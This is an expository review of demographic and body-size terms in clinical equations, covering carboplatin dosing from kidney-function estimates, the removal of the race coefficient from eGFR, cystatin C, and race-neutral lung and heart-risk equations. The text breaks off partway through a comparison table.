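Studies comparing carboplatin doses based on different kidney equations have not always put the equations in the same unit. Akgül and colleagues recalculated the doses of 96 Australian patients with lung cancer, whose doctors had used Cockcroft–Gault. Up to 17% had received a dose at least 20% higher than another equation would have given, and 20% had received a dose at least 20% lower. Cockcroft–Gault seemed to overestimate kidney function in heavier patients and underestimate it in lighter ones. But the main comparison set absolute Cockcroft–Gault values against indexed values from the other equations, and that mismatch alone would produce this pattern. Akgül and colleagues also calculated BSA-adjusted doses, which is the fairer test.

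Fortunato, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of the estimated glomerular filtration rate equation on carboplatin dosing*, recalculated 487 doses for 126 patients at a Portuguese hospital. Switching from Cockcroft–Gault to CKD-EPI raised the average dose by 52 mg, and individual changes ranged from a 24% cut to a 71% increase. Their methods section doesn't mention converting the CKD-EPI values to mL/min before using the Calvert formula, though they had calculated each patient's BSA. The average BSA was 1.68 m², so converting would have closed only about a quarter of the average gap in GFR. Converting would have mattered more for small patients, and the largest discrepancies were in thin men. Since Cockcroft–Gault also gives thin people low values, the study can't show how much of the discrepancy came from the units.

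The same paper labels the Du Bois formula as Mosteller's and combines the 2021 equation's leading constant with exponents and multipliers from CKD-EPI 2009. As printed, the equation gives the 60-year-old woman an eGFR of 49 instead of 52. It is unclear whether the researchers calculated with this version or only misprinted the equation, but anyone who copied it would repeat the mistake.

### What regulators and professional bodies recommend

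The FDA's *Pharmacokinetics in Patients with Impaired Renal Function* (2024), a non-binding guidance document for drug companies, advises them to base dosing recommendations on the patient's own GFR in mL/min, because the kidneys clear a drug in proportion to it. Companies should therefore de-index an eGFR by the calculation above. The FDA prefers eGFR to Cockcroft–Gault for new studies because laboratories already report it, but accepts any current and widely used equation. It groups study participants with cut-offs of 90, 60 and 30 mL/min. These resemble the cut-offs for KDIGO's stages but are absolute values, and the FDA warns against using them to classify kidney disease.

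*Prevention and Management of Carboplatin Nephrotoxicity* summarises the carboplatin advice in ADDIKD, an international guideline on cancer drugs in kidney disease. The guideline advises using a measured GFR in the Calvert formula where possible, in mL/min and not indexed to body surface area. A measured GFR matters most when treatment aims at a cure or when an estimate is likely to be misleading, such as after an amputation or with an eGFR of 45 or less.

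In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) published a consensus statement with five American pharmacy organisations, including the Hematology/Oncology Pharmacy Association. It supports replacing Cockcroft–Gault with CKD-EPI 2021, "adjusted for body surface area", for medication decisions in adults. In the statement, "adjusted" means de-indexed, in mL/min, which is easy to misread because the laboratory's figure per 1.73 m² is also adjusted for BSA. The statement allows exceptions for current trials of drugs with a narrow margin between effective and toxic doses, where the protocol requires another method. In July the National Kidney Foundation announced a group to help hospitals make the change.

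### The dispute over replacing Cockcroft–Gault

One argument for switching is that Cockcroft–Gault predicts creatinine clearance, which overestimates filtration because it includes creatinine that the tubules secrete. Mohamed and colleagues put the secreted share at 10% to 40% of creatinine clearance and note that it grows as kidney function falls, so the overestimate is worst in the patients who most need a reduced dose. They advise against using the formula for dosing at all.

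The June statement also cites direct evidence from drug levels. De-indexed CKD-EPI 2021 predicted the clearance of the antibiotics vancomycin, cefepime, meropenem and the aminoglycosides better than Cockcroft–Gault did with either total body weight or a variable dosing weight. Some pharmacists object that most drugs cleared by the kidneys have no such data, and they want studies of high-risk drugs to come first.

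The change also raises some doses. If the woman in the example were 80, with the same weight and creatinine, Cockcroft–Gault would give 35 mL/min and de-indexed CKD-EPI 2021 would give 43, or 22% more. Older drug labels set their cut-offs using Cockcroft–Gault, so using a different estimate with those labels changes who qualifies for a reduced dose. But keeping the old formula does not reproduce the original studies, because creatinine tests have changed. The case for switching therefore looks strong for the antibiotics that researchers have tested, and weaker for a frail 80-year-old taking a drug they have not tested.

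### Obesity

BSA formulas use total body weight, and so does Cockcroft–Gault unless the user substitutes another weight. Suppose the 60-year-old woman weighed 120 kg instead of 60 kg, with the same height and creatinine.

| Method | GFR or clearance (mL/min) | Carboplatin dose at AUC 5 (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft–Gault, actual weight (120 kg) | 94 | 597 |
| Cockcroft–Gault, adjusted weight (79 kg) | 63 | 438 |
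| Cockcroft–Gault, ideal weight (52 kg) | 41 | 331 |
| CKD-EPI 2021, de-indexed with Mosteller (2.31 m²) | 69 | 471 |
| CKD-EPI 2021, de-indexed with Du Bois (2.18 m²) | 65 | 451 |
| CKD-EPI 2021, wrongly left indexed | 52 | 384 |

Adjusted weight is ideal weight plus 40% of the amount by which actual weight exceeds it. The highest of the three Cockcroft–Gault doses is 1.8 times the lowest. According to the June statement, pharmacists and hospitals apply the weights inconsistently. For overweight patients, the FDA considers ideal or adjusted weight likely to be more accurate than actual weight.

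The two BSA formulas agreed to within 0.01 m² when she weighed 60 kg but differ by 0.13 m² at 120 kg. Redlarski, Palkowski and Krawczuk, in *Body surface area formulae*, found that discrepancies between most of the known formulas can reach 0.5 m², which would change her GFR by 15 mL/min.

De-indexed GFR can be wrong even when BSA is correct. Fat adds surface but needs less filtration than other tissue, so de-indexing may overcorrect. CKD-EPI, however, underestimates measured GFR when body mass index is above 40, and this patient's is 47. These errors have opposite effects, and nobody can tell from height and weight which is larger in a given patient. Researchers have proposed indexing GFR to lean mass, total body water or the fluid outside cells, but Mohamed and colleagues found no proven clinical advantage for any of these. For a drug with a narrow safety margin, a patient like this needs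 a measured GFR.

Weight loss can make kidney function appear to improve when it has not, because losing muscle lowers creatinine and losing fat lowers cystatin C. Mohamed and colleagues recommend using measured, indexed GFR to follow patients who are losing weight, including those in trials of weight-loss drugs.

### Chemotherapy doses based on body surface area

For most older cancer drugs, the protocol gives a dose per square metre, which the pharmacist multiplies by the patient's BSA. At 100 mg/m², the 60 kg woman would receive 163 mg and a patient with a BSA of 2.4 m² would receive 240 mg. Unlike de-indexing, this rule depends on the empirical claim that patients clear the drug in proportion to their BSA.

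The historical case for dosing chemotherapy by body surface area (BSA) is weak. Faisal, Tang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not All Body Surface Area Formulas Are the Same* that early chemotherapy used fixed doses or body weight. Doctors switched to BSA after researchers recommended it for converting animal doses to human ones. It stayed in use for adults, although *Neutrophil-guided dosing of anthracycline–cyclophosphamide-containing chemotherapy in patients with breast cancer* finds no proper scientific rationale for that.

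For most cancer drugs studied, scaling doses by BSA does not make blood levels more alike between patients. With irinotecan, a single fixed dose gave results no more variable than BSA dosing. Sacco, Botten and colleagues (2010), in *The Average Body Surface Area of Adult Cancer Patients in the UK*, give the example of etoposide, whose clearance has a standard deviation equal to 30% of its mean. A patient one standard deviation above the mean differs from the average patient in clearance by as much as a BSA of 1.8 m² differs from 1.4 m². Scaling by size cannot remove variation from other sources, such as genes that affect drug metabolism.

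The lack of a link between BSA and toxicity is common but weak evidence against BSA dosing if the patients received BSA-based doses. Successful BSA dosing would also produce no link, because larger patients would receive proportionately more drug and have the same exposure. This problem may apply to a 2004 paclitaxel study by Miller and colleagues, which found no significant link between BSA and low white cell counts. *Synergy of Body Composition, Exercise Oncology, and Pharmacokinetics* cites that result as evidence against BSA dosing. Comparisons with a fixed dose are more informative. In a large group of patients on high-dose methotrexate, *Evaluation of body-surface-area adjusted dosing of high-dose methotrexate by population pharmacokinetics* found that BSA and fixed dosing differed meaningfully only for people with very low or very high BSA. It suggests dose bands as a reasonable compromise.

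Defenders of BSA dosing mostly argue that nothing better is available, and Faisal and colleagues also give this as the reason it is still used. Defenders also have some evidence that it is safe in obese patients. The American Society of Clinical Oncology recommends calculating BSA from actual weight because full doses have not caused more toxicity in these patients. The society also sees no benefit in capping BSA at 2 m², which would cut the dose by 17% for a patient with a BSA of 2.4 m².

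Carboplatin is the main exception among the older drugs. Doctors could stop using BSA for it because it leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, whose function they can estimate. Calvert and colleagues found no significant correlation between BSA and clearance by other routes (r = 0.31), but they studied only 13 patients, too few to exclude a moderate one. Newell, who helped develop the Calvert formula, later asked whether it was "time to stop using surface area" in the subtitle of an editorial, *Getting the right dose in cancer chemotherapy* (2002). Most other cytotoxic drugs have no equally convenient measure of clearance. Monitoring blood levels is an alternative, and is standard for high-dose methotrexate, but for many drugs the relation between blood level and effect is too unclear to guide the dose.

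## The race coefficient in kidney function equations and its removal

Until 2021, American laboratories commonly applied another demographic multiplier to eGFR for patients recorded as Black. It changed the result less than the sex term does, but people argued much more fiercely over removing it. Several research groups have since tested both sides' claims against measured GFR.

### How race entered the equations

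The MDRD investigators included ethnicity among their 16 candidate variables. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black participants had a higher measured GFR than white participants, so the variable stayed in the equation. A large national survey had already found higher creatinine levels in Black Americans. The 1999 equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.180, and the later four-variable version multiplied it by 1.212.

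Mohottige and colleagues object to how the study classified people. Its staff assigned ethnicity themselves, probably from skin colour, and counted 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 other participants as white. About 12% of the participants were Black, so the race coefficient that laboratories later applied across the country was based on roughly 200 Black people, all with kidney disease.

CKD-EPI 2009 had many more Black participants, 2,601 of 8,254. A large share came from the African American Study of Kidney Disease and Hypertension, whose participants had high blood pressure and reduced kidney function but not diabetes, a leading cause of kidney failure. Nearly half had an annual income below $15,000. Only 69 of the 2,601 were prospective kidney donors, compared with 961 of the other participants, so the data include few healthy Black people. The fitted multiplier was 1.159 (95% confidence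 interval 1.144 to 1.170). The interval is narrow because the sample was large, but that doesn't mean the multiplier holds for Black people in other countries or in better health.

### What the coefficient did to a result

A 60-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL has an eGFR of 49 by CKD-EPI 2009, or 57 if her record says that she is Black. CKD-EPI 2021 gives 52 in either case. All three values are in stage G3a. With a creatinine of 1.1, the values would be 54, 63 and 58, in the same order, and only 63 is above the chronic kidney disease threshold of 60.

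The multiplier also meant that Black patients reached every fixed cut-off at a lower unadjusted eGFR. American patients can start to accrue waiting time for a transplant when their reported eGFR falls to 20. For a Black patient, a reported 20 corresponded to 17.3 before the multiplier (20 ÷ 1.159).

| Decision | Cut-off | Value before the multiplier, CKD-EPI 2009 | Value before the multiplier, MDRD |
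|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of chronic kidney disease | 60 | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| Referral to a kidney specialist | 30 | 25.9 | 24.8 |
| Transplant listing | 20 | 17.3 | 16.5 |

For the 60-year-old woman, CKD-EPI 2009 gave an eGFR of 20 at a creatinine of 2.51 mg/dL if she was not Black and 2.83 if she was. The 2021 equation gives an eGFR of 20 at 2.65, regardless of race.

Critics pointed out that Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of white Americans, yet the equation made their kidneys look healthier. Defenders answered that a lower eGFR can also disadvantage patients, because it can rule out metformin, exclude them from clinical trials and reduce their chemotherapy doses. If the woman had a BSA of 1.73 m², the Calvert formula at a target AUC of 5 would give her 408 mg of carboplatin with the coefficient and 369 mg without it. The right dose depends on whether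 the coefficient brought the estimate closer to her true GFR.

### The muscle-mass explanation

To explain their finding, the MDRD investigators wrote that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Mohottige and colleagues consider the supporting studies weak because they used convenience samples and unvalidated ways of measuring muscle. One studied children, and the title of another, on a muscle enzyme, describes the racial variation as "unrelated to lean body mass".

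Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, tested the muscle explanation directly. They used measured GFR, body composition and 24-hour creatinine excretion from 1,248 participants, 458 of them Black, in the Chronic Renal Insufficiency Cohort (CRIC), a long-running American study of people with kidney disease. At the same age, sex and measured GFR, Black participants had 10.7% more creatinine in the blood than non-Black participants. They also had more fat-free mass (62.3 kg against 58.6 kg) and excreted more creatinine (1,470 mg a day against 1,325 mg), as the muscle explanation predicts.

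Adding these measurements to the equation shrank the race term but did not eliminate it, which suggests that muscle is not the whole explanation. In this group, the term fell from 12.8% to 12.4% with fat-free mass added, and to 10.7% with urinary creatinine added instead. The best combination of measurements left it at 8.7%, so they accounted for about a third of the difference. Some of the rest may be measurement error, because people often collect 24-hour urine incompletely and an imprecise measure of creatinine production cannot account for its full effect. Hsu and colleagues found no racial difference in how much creatinine the kidney tubules secrete, and Black participants reported eating less protein, so neither seems to explain the rest. The gut also removes some creatinine, but the study did not measure this. The cause of the remaining difference is still unknown.

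Researchers also tried replacing race with genetic ancestry. Creatinine was 1.3% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of African ancestry, and an equation with ancestry was as accurate as one with race. These results do not settle whether the difference in creatinine is genetic, because ancestry and recorded race overlap so heavily in the United States that either could reflect diet, income or some other social factor. Using ancestry would also require a genetic test for every patient.

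### The task force and the 2021 equation

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on race in the diagnosis of kidney disease. Over ten months it compared 26 ways of estimating GFR, considering their accuracy, the availability of the tests and the consequences for patients. It also heard testimony from patients, doctors and students. It recommended that all American laboratories adopt CKD-EPI 2021 immediately and that doctors use cystatin C more often, especially when they have reason to doubt a creatinine estimate. Four of the new equation's developers were also on the task force.

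The developers' comparison of dropping and refitting, on 4,050 people from 12 studies outside the original data, also covered cystatin C:

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | P30, Black participants | P30, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, 2009, with race coefficient | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, 2009, coefficient deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
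| Creatinine, 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Cystatin C, 2012 | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, 2021 | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

The 2021 creatinine equation put 61.8% of Black participants and 66.7% of others in the correct GFR stage, compared with 63.2% and 68.5% for the 2009 equation, which included a race coefficient. The change slightly reduced accuracy, so the case for it rests on fairness and on not having to sort patients by race. Inker and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap between the groups could lead to systematic differences in care.

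The test provides almost no evidence about estimates near the transplant cut-off, where accuracy matters most, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. Only 140 of the 579 were women.

A later meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024), is broader but harder to interpret. It combined 12 studies with 44,721 participants. Pooled P30 for the creatinine-only equations was 82.6% in Black participants and 87.2% in others, both below the 90% that KDIGO treats as optimal. On average, these equations underestimated GFR by 2.1 units in Black participants and 1.3 in others. These small averages can be misleading because the pool mixes equations with and without the race coefficient, and their errors run in opposite directions. Individual results for Black participants ranged from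 9.0 units too high to 12.3 too low.

### Who gained and who lost a diagnosis

Inker and colleagues applied the equations to a national health survey from 1999 to 2002 and scaled the results to the adult population of 2019:

| Adults with chronic kidney disease (millions) | 2009, with coefficient | 2009, coefficient deleted | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.56 | 5.65 | 5.18 |
| Everyone else | 25.17 | 25.17 | 22.02 |

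The 2021 equation adds about 620,000 Black adults to the number counted as having kidney disease and removes more than 3 million non-Black adults. It therefore changes the diagnosis of about five times as many non-Black adults as Black adults, although the public debate was almost entirely about Black patients. It also cuts the number of non-Black adults with an eGFR below 30 from 1.10 million to 0.81 million, which would mean fewer referrals to specialists in that group.

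Hospitals that simply deleted the coefficient caused a larger shift among Black patients. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that deletion would raise the share of Black adults with an eGFR below 60 from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of 981,038 people. In the health system for military veterans, the increase would be 84,988.

A new diagnosis can bring earlier treatment, a specialist referral and, in the United States, Medicare coverage for nutrition therapy. It can also be wrong and lead doctors to withhold a useful drug. People who lose the diagnosis may miss treatment or receive a drug that their kidneys cannot clear.

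### The dispute over the CRIC data

Before the task force finished, two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same American cohort, CRIC. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied 1,658 Black adults from the cohort. Among those with a measured GFR below 45, CKD-EPI 2009 overestimated GFR, and removing the coefficient brought the estimates closer to the measurements. They took this as a reason to stop using the coefficient.

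Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation*, reproduced the overestimate and then traced it to the way the analysis had selected patients. They sorted the same cohort in two ways, by measured GFR and by estimated GFR:

| Group | Number | Mean measured GFR | Mean eGFR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured GFR below 45, Black | 269 | 31.9 | 35.9 | 4.0 too high |
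| Measured GFR below 45, not Black | 420 | 31.9 | 35.2 | 3.2 too high |
| Measured GFR 45 or above, Black | 259 | 62.8 | 57.7 | 5.2 too low |
| Measured GFR 45 or above, not Black | 474 | 63.1 | 56.0 | 7.2 too low |
| eGFR below 45, Black | 258 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 0.7 too low |
| eGFR below 45, not Black | 453 | 35.1 | 34.0 | 1.1 too low |

A simplified example shows why the two ways of sorting disagree. Suppose half the people with a given age, sex and creatinine level have a true GFR of 40 and half have 60. The best estimate for all of them is 50, which is correct on average. Among those with a measured GFR below 45, everyone has a GFR of 40 and an estimate of 50, so the equation seems to overestimate by 10. Among those above 45, it seems to underestimate by 10. No equation based on creatinine, age and sex could avoid this, because sorting by measured GFR separates people whose estimates are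 too high from those whose estimates are too low.

The table supports this, since the 2009 equation also overestimated GFR in non-Black participants with a measured GFR below 45, who had no race multiplier. In a group selected for low measured GFR, any change that lowers the estimates looks like an improvement, and deleting the coefficient lowers Black participants' estimates by 14%. Doctors, however, have an estimate and want to know the true value. Among Black participants with an eGFR below 45, the estimate with the coefficient was almost exactly right on average.

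This is a strong objection, but CRIC was one of the ten studies that supplied data for CKD-EPI 2009, so the equation's good fit in CRIC is not independent confirmation. Zelnick and colleagues were also right that a patient whose true GFR is below 20 but whose estimate is above 20 will wait too long for a referral. That happens to patients of every race, and removing race from the equation does not prevent it.

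Mohottige and colleagues' other main result does not depend on how they selected patients. They report that the participants would have reached an eGFR of 20 about 1.9 years sooner without the coefficient. This shows how much the coefficient delayed eligibility, but not which date was right.

### Cystatin C

Using cystatin C instead of creatinine removes much of the reason for the dispute. In the ancestry study, the average cystatin C level in Black participants differed from that in others by 0.03% at the same age, sex and measured GFR. An equation using cystatin C, age and sex underestimated GFR by a median of 0.33 units in Black participants and 0.29 in others, and adding race or ancestry did not improve it. Hsu and colleagues concluded that doctors should switch to cystatin C, but did not support taking race out of the creatinine equations.

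Suppose the 60-year-old woman has a cystatin C level of 1.2 mg/L. Without using race, the CKD-EPI equation based on cystatin C alone gives her 58, and the 2021 equation that uses both markers gives 56.

For an individual patient, cystatin C alone is no more reliable than creatinine. Its P30 in the 2021 test was 84.6% for Black participants and 88.9% for others. The equation combining both markers had a P30 above 90% in both groups, probably because muscle raises creatinine and body fat raises cystatin C, so the errors partly cancel. The combined equation still leaves a gap of 3.0 units between Black and non-Black participants, because half of it depends on creatinine.

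Most cystatin C equations still include a sex term. The CKD-EPI version multiplies a woman's result by 0.932. The European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC) has a cystatin C equation that uses neither sex nor race. It divides the patient's cystatin C level by a typical value for healthy people, which is the same for men and women and rises after age 50. For this woman, it gives 62. Its data included Black participants from France, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whereas the consortium's earlier creatinine equation included no Black patients, according to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*.

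The cystatin C test matters more for Black Americans now that the creatinine equation has no race term. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (An, Mokwatsi and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2021 creatinine equation with the 2021 combined equation, which also uses cystatin C, in 9,691 American adults. Creatinine alone put 431 of 1,760 Black participants (24%) in a worse GFR stage than the combined equation did, compared with 1,042 of 7,931 others (13%). The survey did not measure GFR, so the comparison assumes that the combined estimate is more accurate, as the 2021 testing of the equations suggests. Estimates that used cystatin C also improved predictions of who would die, while those from creatinine alone did not.

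The obstacles are practical. The test costs more than a creatinine test, and Hsu and colleagues note that laboratories still have to standardise it. They expect the price to fall as more doctors order the test.

### Correcting the transplant waiting list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, banned race-based eGFR for kidney candidates from July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that the ban did not help Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time might have started late because of the old equation. A second rule, effective January 2023, gave transplant centres a year to tell everyone on their lists about the change, identify affected patients and apply for corrected start dates.

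To qualify, a patient needs an old blood test that gives an eGFR above 20 with the race coefficient and 20 or below without it. With CKD-EPI 2009, the reported value must be between 20 and 23.2. If a laboratory reported 22 for a Black patient in 2018, the value without the coefficient was 19, and the patient's waiting time can start from the date of that test. In the United States, waiting time strongly influences who gets a kidney from a deceased donor.

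Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access*, examined what happened at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. The centre had 274 Black candidates to review:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory record | 104 |
| Already transplanted | 26 |
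| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained a total of 298 years of waiting-time credit, with a mean of 2.7 years, a median of 1.7, and a maximum of 21. (The paper swaps the mean and median in one place.) By July 2024, 27 of them had received a kidney, but the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have had a transplant by then anyway. The correction did not change the number of donated kidneys, so each patient who moved up the list moved ahead of someone else.

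The 104 patients with no qualifying record made up almost half of those still waiting. Some of them may never have had an eligible result, but others probably had one at an emergency department, a family doctor's office or a commercial laboratory whose records the centre could not see. The patients who gained time and those who did not were similar in insurance, education and neighbourhood deprivation, but the centre more often had only blood tests from dialysis for those who gained nothing. Obayemi and colleagues suggest employing staff to help patients find old results. Other centres have reported success rates of 26% and 54%, compared with 40% at Northwestern.

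### Evidence from Africa, Europe and Asia

The coefficient came from American data, and outside the United States it often made estimates much worse. Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, found 12 studies that compared estimates with and without the coefficient against measured GFR in Black adults. Their results for CKD-EPI 2009 include:

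| Black participants | Error with coefficient | Error without | P30 with | P30 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo and Ivory Coast, 494 people | 13.3 too high | 0.0 | 64.6% | 77.7% |
| South Africa, 80 people of mixed race | 20.3 too high | 7.9 too high | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| United Kingdom, 266 hospital patients | 20.0 too high | 7.0 too high | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| United States, people without HIV | 5.1 too high | 8.2 too low | 87.9% | 88.1% |
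| United States, CKD-EPI's own data, 2,601 people | 0.0 | 4.0 too low | – | – |

Umeukeje and colleagues fairly conclude that most studies favoured removing the coefficient. But half of the studies came from Africa, and one of the three American studies was the analysis by Zelnick and colleagues, which has a selection problem. The other two American studies are more mixed. The review therefore makes a strong case against using the coefficient in Africa and Europe, but a weaker case against using it in the population that supplied the original data.

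These results also undermine the idea that the coefficient captured something biological about being Black. If it did, it should have worked at least as well for people in Kinshasa as for Black Americans. Among healthy South Africans aged 20 to 30, An and colleagues found slightly lower creatinine in Black participants than in white ones (0.72 against 0.76 mg/dL), the reverse of the American pattern. The Black participants were a little lighter for their height, which may partly explain the difference.

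The 2021 equation may not suit African patients either. It gives higher values than CKD-EPI 2009 without its coefficient, for example 52 instead of 49 for the 60-year-old woman. The 2009 equation without the coefficient was already correct on average in the Congolese and Ivorian study, and already too high in the South African and British ones. Unless those samples were unusual, the 2021 equation would move estimates a few units further from the true values.

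The standard equations never had a multiplier for people of Asian descent and treated them as part of the non-Black group. Mohottige and colleagues list studies from Japan, China, India, Pakistan and Singapore in which MDRD or CKD-EPI fitted poorly. CKD-EPI researchers tried using four racial categories instead of two, but the estimates were still off by 30 to 35 units in Japanese and South African groups. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* reports that CKD-EPI 2009 substantially overestimated GFR in preliminary data from India. The researchers then measured GFR in 412 kidney patients and prospective donors to test the newer equations. Low meat consumption and smaller muscles would both produce this kind of error, and both vary within India as well as between countries.

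### Which equation laboratories use in 2026

The task force's advice does not bind laboratories, and the transplant network's ban covers only transplant candidates. American practice has largely moved to CKD-EPI 2021, but the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports CKD-EPI 2009 without its value for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of the marker in people with diabetes. The federation's reason is that Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population. It also recommends more use of cystatin C. For patients who are not Black, the 2009 equation is more accurate than the 2021 one, with a median error 3.4 units smaller in the American test. The federation's choice would make estimates less accurate for Black Europeans if the American pattern applied to them, but the British data suggest that it does not.

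Some European laboratories use the EKFC creatinine equation instead. The same blood sample from the 60-year-old woman would give an eGFR of 52 in most American hospitals, 49 in a European hospital that follows the federation, and 48 in one that uses EKFC. These small differences can matter close to a threshold. With a creatinine of 1.07 mg/dL, her eGFR would be just under 60 by the 2021 equation and about 56 by the 2009 one.

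Comparing old results with new ones causes a larger problem. When a laboratory switched from CKD-EPI 2009 to CKD-EPI 2021, a Black patient's eGFR could fall from 57 to 52 with no change in creatinine, while a white patient's rose from 49 to 52. A doctor or program that treats each patient's two results as a trend would wrongly identify the first patient as getting worse and the second as recovering. Recalculating the older result from the stored creatinine with the 2021 equation avoids this mistake.

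## Demographic terms in lung, heart, liver and other scores

Kidney equations are the best-studied of the many clinical tools that include demographic terms. Floyd, Pillai and Artiga (2026), in *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, cite a 2025 count of 42 risk calculators, five laboratory tests and 15 medications that take race into account in some way. Since 2021 medical bodies have removed race from several of the best-known tools. The American transplant system added a sex term to its liver score in 2023, while European cardiologists removed one from a stroke score in 2024.

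### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out after a deep breath. The two main results are the forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of the whole breath, and the FEV1, the volume blown out in the first second. Tall people and young adults have larger lungs, so the software divides each result by the value it predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Until recently the prediction also depended on race.

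In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published the equations that became standard. GLI-2012 has separate formulas for men and women, and each multiplies its prediction by a constant for the patient's ethnic group. For a man's FEV1 the constant is 0.85 for Black patients, 0.97 for north-east Asian patients and 0.92 for south-east Asian patients, with white patients as the reference. These constants make a patient's lungs look healthier by lowering the predicted value that the patient's result is compared with. The race coefficient in the kidney equations also made a Black patient's kidneys look healthier, but it did so by raising the patient's own result.

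The idea that Black people have smaller lungs is much older than these equations. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who measured a 20% deficit in enslaved people and used it to defend slavery. The adjustment in many modern spirometers came from a 1974 study of asbestos workers, which found a 13% difference between Black and white men and did not account for their living conditions.

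GLI Global, published in 2022, has no ethnic constant. Its developers refitted the equations with weights that made each group count equally, so its predictions fall between the old ones for white and Black people. Suppose a white man blows an FEV1 of 2.9 litres and GLI-2012 predicts 4.0. The GLI Global row below is approximate because it averages the four groups' constants.

| Equation | Predicted FEV1 (litres) | 2.9 litres as a share of predicted |
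|---|---|---|
| GLI-2012, white | 4.0 | 73% |
| GLI-2012, Black | 3.4 | 85% |
| GLI Global | about 3.7 | about 78% |

In chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, the threshold between mild and moderate disease is an FEV1 of 80% of the predicted value. With this result, a Black man with COPD moves from mild to moderate when the laboratory changes equations, while a white man stays moderate. With an FEV1 of 3.1 litres, the white man would move from moderate (78%) to mild (83%).

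The American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society endorsed GLI Global in 2023. Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, then estimated what a complete switch would do in the United States, using records from 369,077 people. The medical reference service epocrates summarises their main projections:

| Outcome | Americans whose classification may change |
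|---|---|
| Medical impairment rating | 8.16 million |
| Eligibility for certain jobs | 2.28 million |
| COPD grade | 2.05 million |
| Military disability compensation | 413,000 |

Diagnoses of nonobstructive impairment, in which the lungs hold too little air, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Diagnoses of obstruction would change less for Black patients because doctors base them on the ratio of FEV1 to FVC, and the old constants for the two measurements were almost equal, so they nearly cancelled. Managed Healthcare Executive (2024), a trade magazine, reports 110,000 more Black people with an obstructive classification, compared with 2.1 million more white people.

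Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans, an increase Floyd and colleagues put at 17%, and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans. A lower lung function result can also disqualify someone from a job, and the number of Black adults disqualified from firefighting would double. Horsfall and colleagues add that waits for a lung transplant would be 4.3 days shorter for Black and Asian candidates and 1.1 days longer for Hispanic and white candidates.

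Surgery is the most worrying case. A surgeon who removes part of a lung has to judge whether the patient can manage on the rest, and a lower percentage of predicted lung function suggests less reserve. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, the change of equation cut referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%, according to Horsfall and colleagues. Surgeons may decide differently for real patients, because they can order further tests, but a fall of that size in practice would mean that many people miss an operation that might cure them.

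Diao and colleagues found that the two equations predicted symptoms, later disease and death about equally well, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. The effects of the choice depend mostly on the cut-offs that employers, insurers and surgeons apply to the result. Some of those rules are changing. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reports that a team of doctors persuaded the American Medical Association to advise, in its guide to rating permanent impairment, against using race in lung tests.

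### Heart disease: from four equations to two

In 2013 American cardiology bodies published the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. There are separate equations for white women, Black women, white men and Black men, and everyone else uses the white versions. Almost every number differs between the four, so race can't be removed by deleting a single multiplier. The effect of race can also reverse with age. For a 55-year-old man with a total cholesterol of 213 mg/dL, an HDL ("good") cholesterol of 50 and an untreated systolic blood pressure of 120, the risk is 6.1% if he is Black and 5.4% if he is white. At 60, with the same measurements, it is 7.5% if he is Black and 8.2% if he is white.

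The American Heart Association replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations in 2023 with PREVENT, fitted to data from more than 3 million adults. PREVENT drops race but still has separate equations for women and men. It adds eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, so any error in that estimate carries over into the estimate of heart risk. Users can also enter blood sugar, urine albumin and a deprivation index for the patient's zip code.

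The table compares the two for a 60-year-old who has the same cholesterol, a systolic blood pressure of 140 on treatment and an eGFR of 90, and who does not smoke, have diabetes or take a statin.

| Equation | Ten-year risk, woman | Ten-year risk, man |
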